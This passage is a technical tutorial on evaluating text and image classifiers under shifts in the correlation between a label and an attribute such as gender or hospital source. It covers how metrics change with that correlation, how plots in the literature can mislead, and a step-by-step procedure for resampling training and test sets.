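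The distinction matters when someone uses worst-group accuracy to choose between models. On validation data with b = 0.9, the rule that uses gender has the higher worst accuracy over values of z (93.0%, against 84.1% for the core-only rule), but the core-only rule has the higher worst-cell accuracy (84.1% against 46.1%).

Measured worst-cell accuracy does vary a little because of sampling. With 1,000 test users and b_test = 0.9, each conflicting cell contains only 50 people, so the standard error of its accuracy is about 7 points. The lower of two such estimates is on average about 4 points below the true value. At b_test = 0.1, each of these cells has 450 people, so the bias is only about 1.3 points. A plot could therefore show worst-cell accuracy improving slightly as the correlation reverses, even though the classifier has not changed.

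#### Metrics that bend

Any score that averages over individual examples, such as log loss, is linear in b_test for the same reason as accuracy. Other metrics need not be linear. For example, precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct, and both its numerator and denominator can change with b_test. The same is true of F1, which combines precision with recall. With p(y) fixed, F1 is linear if the total number of positive predictions stays the same, which happens when a₁₁ + a₀₁ = a₁₀ + a₀₀. The smoking example meets this condition by symmetry, but a real classifier will rarely meet it exactly.

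AUC compares pairs of people, and b_test changes the mix within both smokers and non-smokers, so AUC is a quadratic function of b_test. In the table, AUC falls by 0.158 over the first half of the range and by 0.286 over the second. Someone who measured only the first half and extended the line would underestimate how much AUC falls when the correlation reverses.

Within each sex, AUC does not fall. The attribute term adds one constant to every woman's log-odds and another to every man's, so the order within each sex stays the same. AUC falls only when women and men are ranked together.

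Tan and colleagues report AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, both for all sources pooled and as an average over the separate sources. On three datasets with a reversed correlation, pooled AUPRC averaged 0.69 for standard training and 0.76 for training on equal-sized cells. The advantage of equal cells disappeared in within-source AUPRC, which excludes comparisons between examples from different sources and averaged 0.74 for standard training and 0.73 for equal cells.

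AUPRC also depends on how common the positive label is. A random ranking has an expected AUPRC of about p(y=1), so a change in p(y=1) changes AUPRC even if the classifier ignores z.

Calibration, the agreement between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy, is best when the test correlation equals the training correlation. The rule for b_train = 0.9 is perfectly calibrated at b_test = 0.9, overconfident below that, and underconfident above it. Accuracy has no special value at b_test = 0.9 and improves above it, while calibration gets worse.

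### Accuracy against log α

Tan and colleagues tested how performance depends on the prevalence ratio α. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model, on text datasets in which z was the source of the text. In training, log α was −0.6, so the positive label was about four times as common in one source as in the other. They then measured each trained model's worst-group accuracy on test sets with log α from −1 to 1, keeping both marginals at one half. Straight lines fitted the results well, with R² values of 0.86, 0.94 and 0.97 on the three datasets, and they concluded that α is a strong indicator of performance under shift.

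Their groups appear to be sources, not cells. According to the appendix, the toolkit computes metrics for each source, for all sources together, as an average over sources, and for the worst case, with no mention of cells. The results also suggest this, since worst-cell accuracy would have changed with α only by chance.

If so, the linear formula predicts most of this result. With balanced marginals, p(y=1|z=0) is 1 − b, so

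α = b / (1 − b), and therefore b = α / (1 + α)

The training value of log α, −0.6, corresponds to b = 0.2, and the range from −1 to 1 corresponds to b = 0.09 to 0.91. As a function of log α, b is S-shaped, but it is nearly straight over this range. A line fitted to it there has an R² of about 0.99 and is off by at most 0.06. Accuracy that is exactly linear in b must therefore look almost linear in log α. Over a wider range, accuracy would level off at both ends.

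The R² values below 0.99 may be due to differences between the five training runs combined in each fit, and to small test sets. The smallest of the three datasets had 1,697 examples after resampling. A fifth of these were for testing, or about 170 per source, so the standard error of each source's accuracy could be as high as 4 points. R² would also be lower if the line bent at the point where the other source became the worse one.

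The good fit is therefore weak evidence about how neural networks behave, since almost any fixed classifier that relies on z would produce one. The slope had to be measured, and R² does not measure it. A fall of 5 points and a fall of 40 can have the same R² if the noise is in proportion. Tan and colleagues suggest that performance is higher when the test α is closer to the training α. Under the linear formula, however, accuracy keeps improving as log α falls past the training value of −0.6 to −1.

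*Building Robust Text Classification Models under Provenance Shift* (Ding, 2024) measures robustness by fitting a line to AUPRC against log α in the test set and taking the absolute value of the slope, so zero means no sensitivity to the shift. Because a useless model can also have a flat line, Ding also reports AUPRC where the test α equals the training α ("best") and where it equals one divided by the training α ("worst"). These are not necessarily the highest and lowest values, since a still stronger correlation can raise performance further and a more complete reversal can lower it further. The relationship between AUPRC and log α may also be curved, in which case the slope is only a summary of it.

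### Why in-distribution accuracy is a poor guide

Tan and colleagues also found that worst-group accuracy at the training correlation did not reliably predict worst-group accuracy at other correlations. A classifier's accuracy at b_train gives one point on its line but not the slope. At b_train = 0.9, a gain of one percentage point in the aligned cells offsets a loss of nine in the conflicting cells. Two classifiers that differ by these amounts have the same in-distribution accuracy, but at b_test = 0.1 the one that is better on the aligned cells is 8 percentage points worse overall.

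The experiment provides weaker evidence than the contrast with α suggests. Each run has only one in-distribution accuracy but a different accuracy on every test set, so in-distribution accuracy cannot explain any of the variation between test sets. It could only explain differences between runs, and each dataset had five runs, all with the same architecture and settings. A fair test would compare many different models at one fixed α.

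Comparing models with different training correlations can be misleading. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018) describes networks trained on five cohorts drawn from the chest X-rays of two hospital systems. The cohorts differed only in how unequal the two systems' pneumonia rates were. On test data from the same systems, AUC was 0.739 when the training rates were equal and up to 0.899 when they were unequal. On data from a third hospital system, the networks trained on unequal rates had no such advantage.

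If the held-out data include z, the four cell accuracies give the whole line without resampling the test set. Using all the held-out examples makes these accuracies more precise. Resampling is still necessary to vary the training correlation.

Tan and colleagues recommend measuring the relationship before deployment and then tracking α in newly labeled data. This can require fewer labels than measuring accuracy directly. Suppose b_test has fallen to 0.5 and 100 new users have known labels and genders. A direct estimate of the smoking classifier's accuracy on these users has a standard error of 4.5 points. Using them only to estimate b_test, and reading the accuracy off the known line, reduces the standard error to 2.6 points. The saving depends on the marginals and the cell accuracies staying the same, and 100 users are too few to check that.

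Predicting accuracy under a shift is much harder without labels. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods that estimate a model's accuracy on unlabeled data, many of them from the model's own confidence, and tested whether each method ranked a set of models in the right order. On CIFAR-10-C, a dataset of artificially corrupted images, nine of the ten methods had a rank correlation above 0.7 with true accuracy. On three datasets with spurious correlations, where the test set was a single disadvantaged group, at most one method exceeded 0.7. The average correlation was 0.06 on Waterbirds, 0.04 on CelebA and −0.25 on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays.

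Yu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence is the cause, because a model that associates blond hair with women may be confident that a blond man is not blond. The smoking example has the same problem in a milder form. When the correlation reverses, average confidence falls by 13 points and accuracy by 42, so a method based on confidence would detect a change but miss most of the drop in accuracy.

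### Two common plots

Landeiro and Culotta introduced two ways of plotting such results in *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias* (2016). They varied b_train and b_test separately from 0.1 to 0.9 (81 pairs in steps of 0.1) and averaged five random splits for each pair. One plot shows accuracy against the correlation gap, which they describe as a view of worst-case scenarios. The other shows what they describe as average-case accuracy, plotted against b_test and averaged over all values of b_train.

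Both plots combine classifiers with different training correlations. For the gap plot, the effect is easy to calculate in the smoking example, using the optimal rule for each b_train:

| δ | Pairs | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 84.1% | 93.0% | 87.7% |
| 0.4 | 7 | 82.0% | 90.2% | 84.3% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 72.1% | 84.1% | 78.1% |
| 1.2 | 3 | 61.7% | 73.8% | 68.1% |
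| 1.6 | 1 | 51.3% | 51.3% | 51.3% |

The average accuracy falls increasingly fast as the gap grows, although each classifier's accuracy follows a straight line. This happens because a large gap requires a strong training correlation, so the classifiers at the edge of the plot rely most on gender. Near the middle, the same gap can arise from very different pairs of correlations. At δ = 0.8, one pair has no correlation in training and a negative one in the test set, and its classifier loses no accuracy because it did not learn to use gender. Another pair goes from a strong correlation to none, and its classifier scores 72.1%. At δ = 0.4, the most accurate classifier is from a pair in which a negative correlation becomes stronger, so the shift helps.

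The b_test plot loses even more information by averaging over b_train. Each classifier's accuracy changes linearly with b_test, rising if b_train is above 0.5 and falling if it is below, and here the slopes cancel exactly. The average is therefore a flat line at 79.7%, even though the individual accuracies range from 51.3% to 93.0%. The core-only rule would also appear as a flat line, at 84.1%. The plot can therefore show that one method is better on average over the chosen values of b_train, but a flat line is not evidence of robustness. Plotting a separate line for each b_train would avoid both problems.

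The direction of the horizontal axis also differs between papers. The 2016 gap plots use the test correlation minus the training correlation. In 2018, Landeiro and Culotta define δ as training minus test, the convention used here. But they then describe δ = −0.6 as a case where the training correlation is much higher, which fits the older definition. The slip is easy to miss because reversing the axis barely changes a nearly symmetric plot. The sign matters more when experiments shift the correlation in only one direction. In those of Tan and colleagues, for example, r goes from −0.6 in training to 0.6 in the reversed test set, so δ is −1.2.

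## How to build the training and test sets

Landeiro and Culotta drew all the training and test sets behind these plots from existing labeled collections. They varied only which examples they selected and left the labels and texts unchanged. In 2016, they set four constraints on this selection. Two create the shift by fixing the share of z=1 examples that have y=1 at b_train in the training set and b_test in the test set. The other two keep p(y) and p(z) the same in both sets.

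The constraints do not determine the marginals, so the experimenter chooses p(y=1) and p(z=1). With those chosen, b fixes all four cell shares by the formulas in the accuracy calculation above. The cell with y=1 and z=1 has share p(z=1) b, and the other three follow by subtraction from the row and column totals.

### Which correlations are possible

No share can be negative, so b has to satisfy

max( 0, 1 − p(y=0)/p(z=1) ) ≤ b ≤ min( 1, p(y=1)/p(z=1) )

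For example, if 20% of users smoke and half of all users are women, b cannot exceed 0.4, the value at which every smoker is a woman.

To aim for a particular correlation instead, solve the earlier formula for b:

b = p(y=1) + r √[ p(y=1) p(y=0) p(z=0) / p(z=1) ]

With balanced marginals, b = (1 + r)/2, so values of b from 0.1 to 0.9 give correlations from −0.8 to 0.8. *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (Landeiro and Culotta, 2017) uses the same range. The largest difference between the training and test correlations is therefore 1.6, which matches the ends of the published plots for Twitter users.

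Other marginals allow a narrower range of correlations, a general property of correlated variables that *An Explicit Formula for Vertex Enumeration in the CUT(n) Polytope* (2025) points out:

| p(y=1) | p(z=1) | Possible b | Possible r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0 to 1 | −0.47 to 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 to 0.4 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 to 1 | −0.25 to 1 |

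The second row resembles the film reviews, where about 18% of the films are horror. If half the reviews are positive, varying b from 0.1 to 0.9 moves r only from −0.37 to 0.37, for a maximum gap of 0.75, so the horizontal axis of Landeiro and Culotta's plot for this dataset runs from −0.7 to 0.7. The same values of b shift the correlation less than half as much as they do for Twitter users.

In the last row, the range of possible correlations extends much further above zero than below it. When the label and the attribute are both rare, they can coincide perfectly, but they coincide so seldom by chance that removing every overlap makes the correlation only weakly negative. A training correlation of 0.8 can drop to zero in the test set, but it can reverse only as far as −0.25.

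### The procedure

1. Record y and z for every example, and divide the collection at random into a training pool and a test pool. If one person contributed several examples, put them all in the same pool.
2. Choose p(y=1), p(z=1), b_train and b_test. Check that both values of b are possible, and compute the four target shares for each set.
3. In each pool, divide the number of available examples in each cell by the cell's target share, ignoring cells with a share of zero. The smallest result is the largest possible size of the set.
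4. Choose a size within that limit. To compare several values of b, use a size that is possible for all of them.
5. Convert the shares to whole numbers. Fix the totals for y=1 and z=1 first, then round the cell with y=1 and z=1, and get the other three by subtraction.
6. Draw the required number of examples from each cell at random, without replacement, and combine them.
7. Recount the cells, compute p(y), p(z), b and r from the counts, and confirm that the two sets share no example and no person.

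In step 5, rounding each cell separately could change the marginals. Rounding one cell and finding the others by subtraction limits the error to b, which is off by at most one half divided by the number of examples with z=1. Even then, the training and test marginals match exactly only if multiplying p(y=1) and p(z=1) by the size of each set gives whole numbers.

One random draw can be unusually easy or hard to classify, so Landeiro and Culotta averaged results over five splits for each pair of b values. If the training and test sets are drawn from separate pools, a classifier trained at one b_train can be tested at every b_test. With nine values of each and five repetitions, this requires 45 training runs, compared with 405 if a new classifier is trained for every pair.

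### An example with 100 users

Landeiro and Culotta illustrate the sampling with 100 Twitter users, 25 in each cell. The label is the user's city, with y=1 for New York and y=0 for Los Angeles, and z=1 for men. They want b_train = 0.3 and b_test = 0.9, with both marginals at one half. The target shares and the largest exact counts are:

| | Available | Training share | Training set | Test share | Test set |
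|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, New York | 25 | 15% | 9 | 45% | 18 |
| Men, Los Angeles | 25 | 35% | 21 | 5% | 2 |
| Women, New York | 25 | 35% | 21 | 5% | 2 |
| Women, Los Angeles | 25 | 15% | 9 | 45% | 18 |
| Total | 100 | 100% | 60 | 100% | 40 |

The largest training share is 35%, which limits the training set to 25/0.35, or 71 users. The largest test share is 45%, which limits the test set to 25/0.45, or 55 users. Every share is a multiple of 5%, so a set's size must be a multiple of 20 for every count to be a whole number. The largest sizes that fit are 60 users for training and 40 for testing.

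Rounding the counts changes b slightly, which allows sets just larger than the limits in step 3. Counts of 11, 25, 25 and 11 make a training set of 72 with b = 0.306, and counts of 25, 3, 3 and 25 make a test set of 56 with b = 0.893. The marginals are still exactly one half.

#### Drawing both sets from one pool

In the illustration, both sets come from the same 100 users. The sets of 60 and 40 would have to overlap, because together they need 27 New York men and there are only 25. The formal description avoids this by starting with separate training and test data.

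It is also possible to draw two non-overlapping sets from a single pool. Each cell then has to supply both sets, so the condition for every cell is

n_train × (training share) + n_test × (test share) ≤ available examples

Here, a training set of 66 users with counts of 10, 23, 23 and 10 and a test set of 34 with counts of 15, 2, 2 and 15 together use every user exactly once. The values of b are 0.303 and 0.882. This works because their average, weighted by the size of each set, is 0.5, the value in the pool. In general, every example can be used if the two sets combined have the same cell shares as the pool. However, changing b_test can change which examples are left for training, so the classifier may need retraining.

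#### How much data the sampling discards

If the pool has equal cells, the largest single set with balanced marginals has a size equal to the pool size divided by the larger of 2b and 2(1 − b). A pool of 6,000 users, the size of the Twitter dataset, allows a set of 6,000 at b = 0.5, 4,286 at b = 0.7 and 3,333 at b = 0.9. Even at b = 1, the set can include half the pool. Landeiro and Culotta mention this loss but do not consider it a problem with several thousand examples.

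The loss can be much greater when the pool's cells are unequal in size. The film dataset has 50,000 reviews, and only 5% of the positive ones are about horror films. If half of all the reviews are positive and 18% are about horror films, there are 1,250 positive horror reviews and 7,750 negative ones. With these marginals, a set with b = 0.1 can have about 47,800 reviews. At b = 0.9, positive horror reviews must make up 16.2% of the set, which limits it to about 7,700. Without a common size, comparing these two sets would mix the effect of the correlation with the effect of having six times as much data.

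### Using the prevalence ratio

Ding and colleagues specify the test set by its prevalence ratio, α = p(y=1|z=1)/p(y=1|z=0), instead of by b. Given α and the marginals, the two conditional probabilities are

p(y=1|z=0) = p(y=1) / [ p(z=0) + α p(z=1) ]

p(y=1|z=1) = α p(y=1) / [ p(z=0) + α p(z=1) ]

The first formula comes from substituting α p(y=1|z=0) for p(y=1|z=1) in the weighted average for p(y=1). Multiplying the first formula by α gives the second. Neither probability can exceed one, which limits α, just as b is limited because the shares can't be negative.

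The data are clinical notes from the Social History Annotation Corpus (SHAC), in which annotators marked mentions of drug abuse. The notes come from the University of Washington Medical Center (UW, z=0) and from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care patients (z=1). In the training set, 50% of the UW notes and 20% of the MIMIC notes were positive, so α_train was 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. Suppose 30% of the notes are from MIMIC. Then p(y=1) is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.41, and the test set must have the same p(y=1). For α_test = 2, the formulas give 31.5% positive notes from UW and 63.1% from MIMIC. The largest possible α_test is 6.36, when every MIMIC note in the test set is positive.

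Ding and colleagues varied the share of MIMIC notes from 0.1 to 0.9 and α_test from 0 to 10, both in steps of 0.05. They kept the training set at 2,000 notes and the test set at 500. Of the 3,417 combinations, 1,287 were possible. For example, a MIMIC share of 80% or more was impossible because it required at least 2,000 of the 2,500 notes to be from MIMIC, and only 1,877 MIMIC notes were available.

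Equal steps in α produce unequal steps in the shift. Of the 201 values, 20 are below 1 and 180 are above it, although α = 0.1 and α = 10 are equally strong shifts in opposite directions when the marginals are balanced. Ding and colleagues noted that the points were therefore unevenly spaced on a logarithmic axis, and Tan and colleagues later used equal steps in log α. However, a logarithmic scale cannot include the two extremes, because log α is infinite if either source has no positive examples.

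The same α can also produce different correlations. With two equally large sources, α = 2 corresponds to r = 0.33 if half the examples are positive, but only r = 0.11 if a tenth are. Results at the same α are therefore not directly comparable across datasets with different marginals.

An earlier code release from the same group, LinguisticAnomalies' *DeconDTN*, performs these calculations. The user supplies the two training prevalences, the share of examples with z=1, α_test, the size of the test set and the ratio of training to test examples. In the documentation's example, the training prevalences are 10% and 50%, 30% of the examples have z=1, α_test is 3 and the test set has 150 examples. Exact counts for these values would require a test set whose size is a multiple of 800. The rounding rule above splits the 150 examples into 19 positive and 26 negative with z=1, and 14 positive and 91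 negative with z=0. The marginals are exact, but α is 3.17 instead of 3. Because such mismatches are common, the software accepts a tolerance for the size of the test set.

### How many clinical notes are usable

The size limit explains why the resampled version of SHAC that Tan and colleagues reported in 2026 has only 2,162 of the original 4,405 notes. They used the design described earlier, with balanced marginals, a log α of −0.6 in the training set, and test sets with log α from −1 to 1. They used 60% of the examples for training, 20% for testing, and 20% for a validation set with the same log α as the training set.

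At log α = −0.6, b is 0.201, so positive MIMIC notes make up 10.0% of the training and validation sets. At the far end of the test range, where log α = 1, b is 0.909 and they make up 45.5% of the test set. The overall requirement is 0.8 × 10.0% + 0.2 × 45.5% = 17.1% of all the examples. SHAC contains 371 positive MIMIC notes, so the total cannot exceed 371/0.171, or about 2,167. The same calculation for each cell, using the most demanding test set, gives:

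| Cell | Available | Training and validation share | Largest test share | Overall requirement | Size limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC, positive | 371 | 10.0% | 45.5% | 17.1% | 2,167 |
| MIMIC, negative | 1,506 | 40.0% | 45.5% | 41.1% | 3,668 |
| UW, positive | 1,040 | 40.0% | 45.5% | 41.1% | 2,533 |
| UW, negative | 1,488 | 10.0% | 45.5% | 17.1% | 8,691 |

The limit is only five notes above the reported size, a difference that rounding could explain. If the user does not specify a size, the toolkit finds one with a greedy search. The calculation also shows which hospital has z=1, because the opposite coding would have allowed only about 900 notes.

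The experimenter could get more notes by changing the design. Stopping the test range at log α = 0.6, an exact reversal of the training value, would raise the limit to about 2,315. Keeping the original test range but lowering the share of positive notes from 50% to 30%, close to the 32% in the full corpus, would raise it to about 3,370, with negative MIMIC notes as the limiting cell. Balanced marginals make results simpler to interpret, but here they lower the limit by more than a thousand notes.

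The other datasets lost a larger share of their examples than SHAC did. Tan and colleagues could use 62,120 of the 392,702 sentence pairs in MultiNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and 8,207 of the 447,998 online comments in Civilcomments. Even a large dataset can be too small for this kind of experiment if one of its cells has few examples.

The toolkit also keeps all of one person's examples in the same split. If a patient has notes in several cells, assigning the patient to one split makes all those notes unavailable to the other, so the cell-by-cell limit may be slightly too high when the training and test sets come from one pool.

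### More than two labels or attribute values

Once the marginals are fixed, a table with K labels and M attribute values has (K − 1)(M − 1) cell shares left to choose. That is one share when the label and attribute are both binary, but six with three labels and four hospitals.

Tan and colleagues define a separate α for each combination, comparing the frequency of label i at attribute value j with its frequency at all other values together. For building the sets, however, LinguisticAnomalies recommends specifying p(z) and the full tables of p(y|z) for training and test. The documentation gives this example:

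| | p(z) | No tumor | Benign | Malignant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 0.2 | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Hospital B | 0.2 | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| Hospital C | 0.3 | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Hospital D | 0.3 | 30% | 30% | 40% |

Weighting the rows by p(z) gives overall label shares, p(y), of 36%, 20% and 44%. A test table has to give the same shares. The user has to check this because p(y) is not among the inputs.

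One way to get a valid test table is to swap the rows of two equally large hospitals, such as A and B. This preserves both marginals for the same reason that swapping the women's and men's smoking rates did in the first example.

Another method, which works for hospitals of any size, is to choose two hospitals and two labels, add the same amount to one pair of diagonally opposite cells, and subtract it from the other pair. For example, we can move 10% of all the examples from "malignant" to "no tumor" at hospital A, and the same number from "no tumor" to "malignant" at hospital C. Hospital A then has 60% with no tumor, 10% benign and 30% malignant, while hospital C has 37%, 30% and 33%. The row and column totals don't change. Repeating this with other hospitals and labels can produce any table with the same totals.

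As in the binary case, the scarcest cell limits the size of the sets, but now more cells could be scarce. Tan and colleagues note that this becomes a serious problem for attributes with hundreds of values, such as rare diseases or particular drugs. Combining rare values into larger groups makes sampling easier but leaves any correlation within those groups uncontrolled. A continuous attribute must first be divided into ranges, which also leaves any correlation within each range uncontrolled.

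### Two attributes at once

In 2018, Landeiro and Culotta also varied two correlations together. They classified Yelp reviews as negative (one or two stars) or positive (four or five stars) and dropped those with three. One pair of attributes was the business's location (Scotland or Wisconsin) and its category (food or not), and the other was the reviewer's gender and the business's category. Two binary attributes and a binary label give eight cells.

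The two correlations limit each other. Suppose that the label and both attributes, z₁ and z₂, are balanced, and that the attributes are independent. Let r₁ and r₂ be their correlations with the label. Then

|r₁| + |r₂| ≤ 1

To prove this, write the two values of each variable as +1 and −1, which does not affect the size of the correlations. Each variable then has mean 0 and variance 1, so r₁ is the average of y z₁ and r₂ is the average of y z₂. Adding them gives

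r₁ + r₂ = average of y (z₁ + z₂)

The sum z₁ + z₂ is zero when the attributes differ and +2 or −2 when they agree. Independent, balanced attributes agree half the time, so y(z₁ + z₂) is at most 2 in half the cases and zero in the rest, and its average is at most 1. Swapping +1 and −1 in either attribute reverses the sign of its correlation, but the argument still works, so the bound holds for every combination of signs. This proves the inequality.

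Every pair of correlations within the bound is possible. It is enough to set

p(y=+1|z₁,z₂) = (1 + r₁z₁ + r₂z₂) / 2

and give each combination of z₁ and z₂ a quarter of the examples. For r₁ = 0.6 and r₂ = 0.3, the shares of positive labels in the four combinations are 95%, 65%, 35% and 5%. For r₁ = r₂ = 0.6, the first would have to be 110%. The formula is not the only choice, because the effect of one attribute on the label could also depend on the other. Leaving out such an interaction in both sets ensures that it does not become a further difference between them.

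On a graph with r₁ and r₂ as axes, the possible values form a diamond with corners at 1 and −1. The axes of the Yelp figures are the correlation gaps, δ₁ and δ₂. Each gap is a difference between two correlations, so its size is at most the sum of their sizes. Applying the bound to the training set and again to the test set gives

|δ₁| + |δ₂| ≤ 2

This is a diamond twice as large, and every point in it is possible, for example with training correlations of δ₁/2 and δ₂/2 and test correlations of the opposite sign. Landeiro and Culotta describe their plot as diamond-shaped and say the blank areas are shifts for which they could not create datasets. The bound explains that shape if they kept the attributes balanced and independent, but they do not say whether they did. A shortage of reviews in some cells could also have removed the corners of the square.

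If the attributes have a correlation ρ with each other, they agree in a share (1 + ρ)/2 of the cases. The same proof then gives

|r₁ + r₂| ≤ 1 + ρ and |r₁ − r₂| ≤ 1 − ρ

At ρ = 0.5, both attributes can have a correlation of 0.75 with the label, but if one correlation is positive and the other negative, they can only reach 0.25 and −0.25 together. Letting ρ vary between training and test allows more combinations, but then the correlation between the attributes shifts too.

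*Bernoulli Correlations and Cut Polytopes* (Huber and Marić, 2017) shows which sets of correlations are possible for any number of balanced binary variables. These sets form a polytope, a shape with flat sides, and each corner corresponds to a distribution in which every pair of variables either always agrees or always differs. For a label and two attributes, the polytope is a tetrahedron, and its cross-section at ρ = 0 is the diamond. Linear programming, a method for optimizing under linear constraints, can determine whether a given set of correlations is possible.

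A set of correlations may be impossible for binary variables even if each pair is valid on its own and the correlation matrix is positive semidefinite. For example, three normally distributed variables can have correlations of 0.6, 0.6 and 0, but three balanced binary variables cannot. Even a possible combination may need more examples than the pool has, because each additional binary attribute doubles the number of cells. Five binary attributes and a binary label form 64 cells, so a pool of 6,000 users has an average of about 94 users per cell.

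## What the simulation can and cannot isolate

Landeiro and Culotta hold p(y) and p(z) fixed so that only a change in p(y|z) can explain a fall in accuracy. Without this constraint, accuracy can fall because the label has become rarer or because the mix of attribute values has changed, even for a classifier that does not use z.

The original smoking example, in which the overall share of smokers drops from 70% to 30%, shows how large the confusion can be. The Gaussian score from before has a mean of +1 for smokers and −1 for non-smokers. A classifier that sees only this score is most accurate in training with a threshold of −0.42, which favors the more common label. It correctly classifies 92.3% of smokers and 71.8% of non-smokers.

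| | Training, 70% smokers | Test, 30% smokers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that ignores gender | 86.1% | 77.9% | −8.2 |
| Classifier that uses gender | 88.6% | 67.7% | −20.9 |

Someone who tested only the second classifier might attribute all 20.9 points to gender, even though a classifier that ignores gender loses 8.2 points on the same data. When both marginals stay at one half, the classifier that ignores gender scores 84.1% in both sets. Conversely, if the share of smokers rose from 70% to 90%, this classifier would gain 4.1 points, enough to hide a moderate loss from a changed correlation.

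Changing the mix of attribute values has a similar effect. In training, the classifier that uses gender is right for 93.0% of women but 84.1% of men, because half of the men smoke and so being male doesn't help predict smoking. If the share of women drops from 50% to 20% and the smoking rates within each gender stay the same, the classifier's overall accuracy falls from 88.6% to 85.9%.

Tan and colleagues also set both marginals to one half, which removes any effect of a rare label or a rare source. They list this as a limitation because the results may not carry over to unbalanced data.

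### Errors that remain, and how to reduce them

Even when the marginals are fixed, the sets shrink as the correlation gets stronger unless the experimenter holds their size constant. Having fewer examples can lower accuracy by itself. Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) trained a network on breast MRI scans from the *SpurBreast* dataset, using randomly chosen patients with no added correlation. Its test accuracy was 77% with 150 training patients and 82% with 600.

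Sun and colleagues kept the size constant by using 512 chest X-rays in each of 21 test sets. When the total is constant, however, the share and the number of conflicting examples change together. With 2,000 training examples and balanced marginals, 600 examples conflict at b = 0.7 and 200 at b = 0.9. Repeating the sweep at another size shows whether the share or the number matters.

#### Small conflicting cells

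A balanced test set of 500 at b = 0.9 has 225 people in each aligned cell and 25 in each conflicting cell. If the classifier is right about half the time in a conflicting cell, the standard error of its accuracy there is √(0.25/25), or 10 points. A measured accuracy of 50% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 30% to 70%. Overall accuracy is much more precise, with a standard error of at most 2.2 points, because the two conflicting cells make up only a tenth of the set.

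Averaging over repeated draws helps only if the pool contains more examples than one draw uses. If the pool contains 40 examples, repeated draws can't provide more information than those 40 do.

The Waterbirds dataset avoids the problem of small test cells by giving the test set a different mix from the training set. *SwordBench* (2026) reports 56 waterbirds on land among the 4,795 training images and 642 among the 5,794 test images. With the training mix, the test set would have had only about 68. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), which introduced Waterbirds, reports that a standard classifier had 63.7% accuracy in its worst cell, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. With 68 images, the standard deviation would have been 5.8 points.

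#### Several examples from one person

These standard errors assume independent examples. CheXpert, the source of Sun and colleagues' X-rays, has 224,316 images of only 65,240 patients. Suppose 25 images come from five patients, and the classifier is either right about all of a patient's images or wrong about all of them. The standard error then rises from 10 points to 22.

Having images of the same patient in both the training and test sets is worse. The classifier may recognize the patient and repeat the label it learned, which raises accuracy in the conflicting cells too and makes the shift look less harmful. Dividing the data by person, as in the sampling procedure, prevents this. In an experiment with tweets by members of the US Congress, Landeiro and Culotta put no member in both a training set and its corresponding test set. They also averaged the predictions for each member's tweets,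 so that frequent posters did not count more than others.

#### Errors in the recorded attribute

Landeiro and Culotta inferred the gender of their Twitter users from first names, so some of the values must be wrong. They compared the names with lists of 100 common male and 220 common female names from the US census, and discarded users whose names were on both lists.

Suppose that a share e of the recorded values are wrong, that the errors are random, and that the pool has equal cells. The true correlation in any sampled set is then

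r_true = (1 − 2e) × r_recorded

With e = 10%, a recorded correlation of 0.8 is really 0.64, and a recorded gap of 1.6 is really 1.28. In addition, a tenth of the people recorded in the conflicting cells actually belong in the aligned ones, so a classifier that is 46.1% accurate on conflicting cases and 98.2% accurate on aligned ones appears to be 51.3% accurate on conflicting cases. Both effects make the classifier look more robust than it is.

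Checking a random sample of the recorded values by hand gives an estimate of e, which is enough to correct r unless the errors depend on the label or the text. Noise in z also weakens remedies that use z in training, such as back-door adjustment.

#### Attributes that move with z

Changing the correlation between y and z also changes the correlation between y and anything else related to z. Of the clinical notes that Ding and colleagues used, those from the University of Washington are about patients with chronic pain, while those from MIMIC are discharge notes from intensive care. Changing how strongly y correlates with the source of a note therefore also changes how strongly it correlates with the kind of patient and the kind of note.

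Suppose that another attribute, w, is related to y only through z, and that all three are binary and balanced. Then

correlation of y and w = r × (correlation of z and w)

If z and w have a correlation of 0.5, changing r from 0.8 to −0.8 also changes the correlation between y and w from 0.4 to −0.4, so we cannot tell from the fall in accuracy whether the classifier relied on z, on w or on both.

If w is recorded, the experimenter can sample from the eight cells of y, z and w and keep the correlation between y and w at zero. In the example, the bound for two attributes derived earlier then limits r to between −0.5 and 0.5. If w is not recorded, the experimenter should describe z as a bundle of attributes and call what changed "source of the note" rather than "hospital".

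Even a well-controlled sweep covers only the training correlations the experimenter chose. Tan and colleagues trained at one value, log α = −0.6, and recommend simulating shifts in both directions because the pattern may differ between them, for example if one source is harder to classify.

### The assumption about p(x|y,z)

Resampling keeps p(x|y,z) fixed, so the simulation will not show the effect of any change in that distribution in deployment. Sun and colleagues developed a correction method that also assumes p(x|y,z) stays fixed, and they call this assumption a central weakness of their approach.

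Language can change, for example. Suppose many smokers switch to vaping and stop mentioning lighters, so their average score drops from +1 to +0.5. A rule that ignores gender is then right for 69.1% of smokers instead of 84.1%, and its overall accuracy drops to 76.6% whatever the value of b_test. Its accuracy would still be 84.1% on every test set resampled from the older tweets.

A hospital may buy a type of scanner that produced none of the training images. Resampling cannot imitate this, because it can only draw values of z that are already in the pool.

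A change in labeling practice is harder to notice. Ding and colleagues counted a note as positive if it documented current or past drug abuse. If annotators at one hospital began to count only current abuse, notes about former users would move from the positive cell to the negative one. The distribution of text within both cells would change even though the notes themselves stayed the same.

According to Sun and colleagues, the assumption becomes more plausible as z includes more of the factors that vary. For example, if z records both the hospital and the scanner, a new mix of known scanners changes only the sizes of the cells. However, adding factors to z also creates more cells, with fewer examples in each.

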